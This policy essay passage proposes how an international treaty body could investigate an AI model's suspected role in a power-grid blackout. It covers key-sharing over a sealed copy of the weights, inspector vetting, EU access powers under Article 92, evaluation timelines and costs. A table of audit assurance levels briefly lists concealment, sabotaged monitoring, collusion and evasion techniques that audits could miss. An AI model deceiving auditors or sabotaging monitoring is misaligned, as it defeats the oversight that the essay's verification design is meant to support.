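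Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, at least two designated laboratories must analyse any sample that inspectors send off-site. An AI body could apply the same rule to transcripts and test results, so that a second laboratory in another country checks every conclusion. It should not apply the rule to the weights, because a second working copy would give thieves another target.

Staffing is harder because the people best able to examine advanced models mostly live in the few countries that build them. If the body excluded them all, it would lose much of its expertise. It could let nationals of those countries design tests and read the results, while people from elsewhere handle the weights and the keys. The developer's state might still object. Brundage and colleagues note that export controls can determine whether foreign nationals may see certain information. The treaty would therefore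 have to settle licences before any incident.

States can also weaken a team by rejecting its members one at a time. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several of the International Atomic Energy Agency's most experienced inspectors, as its agreement with the agency allowed. An AI treaty could require states to object when the body publishes its yearly list of inspectors and forbid new objections once an investigation starts.

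Suppose any three of five shares can open the sealed copy. Blocking it then takes three refusals, so a bloc with two shares can neither open the copy nor keep it closed on its own. The developer and its home state count as one bloc, because the state can compel the developer, so they should hold no more than two shares between them. The body could hold a third share, and courts in two unaligned countries could hold one each.

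### If the state refuses

A government could turn the investigators away on the first day, perhaps for a legitimate reason, such as keeping the grid's weak points secret. The investigators would still have the frequency records from abroad. They might also find a copy of the model abroad, since a developer with foreign customers may run it in foreign data centres. Brundage and colleagues mention developers that transfer custom weights to customer-controlled data centres. Another treaty member could order the operator of such a data centre to preserve its logs and its copy of the model.

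The nuclear agency's dispute with North Korea shows how much refusing an inspection can harm both sides. In February 1993, after its samples contradicted the country's account of its plutonium, the agency asked for a special inspection of two sites. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In April, the agency reported the country to the UN Security Council. The agency did not get the inspection, but it had put on record the contradiction that North Korea would not let it resolve.

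An AI investigator in that position should publish on time, call the claim unverified and list what the state withheld. That would give other governments a reason not to adopt their own emergency powers because of the claim.

### How the plan compares with proposed audits

Brundage and colleagues label their four levels of audit assurance AAL-1 to AAL-4. They say their cost estimates are very uncertain. They based their dates for the top two levels on the assumption that serious investment would begin soon after January 2026.

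| Level | Duration | Access | Estimated cost | Expected to be ready | Deception it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Queries, chain of thought, some internal information | $300,000–600,000 | Already | Any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months | Grey-box access, internal documents, interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | Sophisticated fraud, long-running concealment |
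| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 | Sabotaged monitoring, collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Hardware checks, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

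The grid investigation would take roughly as long as an AAL-1 or AAL-2 audit. But it has to consider whether the developer or the government is lying, and AAL-2 auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues want serious incidents to trigger extra reviews, but even an AAL-1 audit typically takes a few weeks.

An incident investigator can partly avoid this problem because one event is much easier to check than a whole company. Foreign frequency records establish when the blackout happened even if the developer lies, but an outsider may never learn who sent the ticket. A single assurance level would hide that difference, so the investigator should state its confidence in each answer separately.

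The same paper's proposals for secure access fit the middle stages well. Auditors would work at the company or on monitored devices, using test environments that the company can't observe. For the most sensitive material, the paper cites the "clean teams" that companies use in mergers, whose members see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest.

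### What European rules allow

The European Union has written the broadest of these powers into law. The text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page allows the Commission to request access to a general-purpose model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It adds access to:

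- the model's weights,
- the infrastructure that hosts the model,
- the system's state while someone is using it, which evaluators may inspect and modify,
- anything that the developer's own employees can access.

The Commission may also order a developer to switch off logging that would record the Commission's tests. If the developer obeys, this removes one of the main weaknesses of remote access.

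Together, these forms of access cover every stage of the grid plan after the first, but the procedure is less suited to a fast investigation. The AI Office has to consult a board of member states before it evaluates a model. The Commission's decision must then specify the tools, conditions and deadline for access, and the time allowed is counted from the next working day. If a developer received the decision at noon on a Friday, its time would start on Monday, when a 72-hour investigation begun at that same moment would have to report.

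The Commission can appoint outside experts quickly if it already has a standing list or uses members of its scientific panel. When it judges their independence, it must consider their contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research would both have such contracts to declare, as would most organisations with recent experience of this work. The regulation requires experts to maintain security protocols but sets no minimum standard for the places where they might handle weights.

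A developer that refuses access faces a fine. In urgent cases, the Commission can also order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. But it needs preliminary evidence that the developer broke the law, and the grid developer might not have.

### Twenty working days and the 72-hour deadline

The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, which allows evaluators to design, debug and run new tests. Those four weeks would take up nearly half of the 60 days, and the first finding would be due long before they ended. An investigator with three days has to arrive with tests that already work, like the simulated substation.

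In practice, evaluators have had to work faster, which has limited what they could assess. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, quotes Anthropic's explanation that Apollo gave no formal assessment of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, because Apollo expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time. Incident investigators who are short of time should also be free to give no answer.

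The code's timetable for reporting incidents is closer to what the case needs. A developer has two days to report a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cyberattack. Since power was restored after six hours, the grid developer could argue that the disruption was not irreversible and that the five-day limit applies. If it learned of the model's role on Tuesday, its report could arrive on Sunday, a day after the investigator's first finding. The first report also doesn't have to analyze the root cause. The developer must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

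The developer writes all these reports, so an investigator would have to verify them. The international body would need its own right to receive the same information within hours.

### Could a developer stall?

A developer could dispute every step. If it spent a week arguing over each of the four moves between stages, it would use up 28 of the 60 days. An investigator who took custody at the start would avoid most of those arguments.

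It would still depend on the developer, though, because the investigator would need the developer's software. To avoid delays between stages, the body can have its inspectors vetted, ship the enclave server and agree the test code from the first day, so that only the use of each arrangement depends on the written reasons. Disputes can go to a mediator named in the treaty, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for audits. If the mediator has to rule within two days and the next stage opens automatically after a ruling against the developer, four disputes take eight days instead of 28.

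Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without good reason. In an ordinary audit, a refusal suggests that the company is hiding a fault. The grid developer has already announced the fault, so its refusal would suggest that the announcement was exaggerated or false. An investigator who says so publicly removes much of what a developer could gain by inventing an incident and then blocking the inquiry.

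Delay can still destroy evidence. The sealed copy protects the weights, but logs expire and witnesses forget or agree on a story. The duty to preserve records therefore has to start in the first hours and cover the developer, the operator and the government.

### Is the preparation worth the cost?

The plan relies on registered hashes, a library of simulated environments, servers, a secure facility and vetted inspectors. Critics could reasonably object to paying for all this every year when nobody knows whether a model will ever attack a grid.

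Few companies would need to take part. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page includes a statement in which the chairs who drafted the code's safety chapter assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. If a standing body cost $10 million a year (an invented figure) and ten developers split the cost equally, each would pay $1 million a year, roughly the price of one AAL-2 audit.

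A US–Canadian task force reported that estimates of the US cost of the August 2003 blackout ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion. At the lower figure, a body costing $10 million a year would pay for itself if its findings reduced the yearly chance of such a blackout by 0.25 percentage points. Nobody has the data to say whether the findings would have that effect. The calculation also leaves out the harm from emergency powers that a government adopts because of a false claim and then keeps.

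Much of the preparation is cheap or useful even in years without an incident. Registering hashes costs almost nothing, developers can use the simulated environments to test models before release, and the inspectors can practise by sealing a copy at short notice. The objection applies most strongly to the secure facility for working custody, which would cost the most and might stand empty for years. The body could prepare everything else first and arrange to borrow a facility. Until it had one, it could still seal a copy on the first day and keep it sealed until there was somewhere safe to open it.
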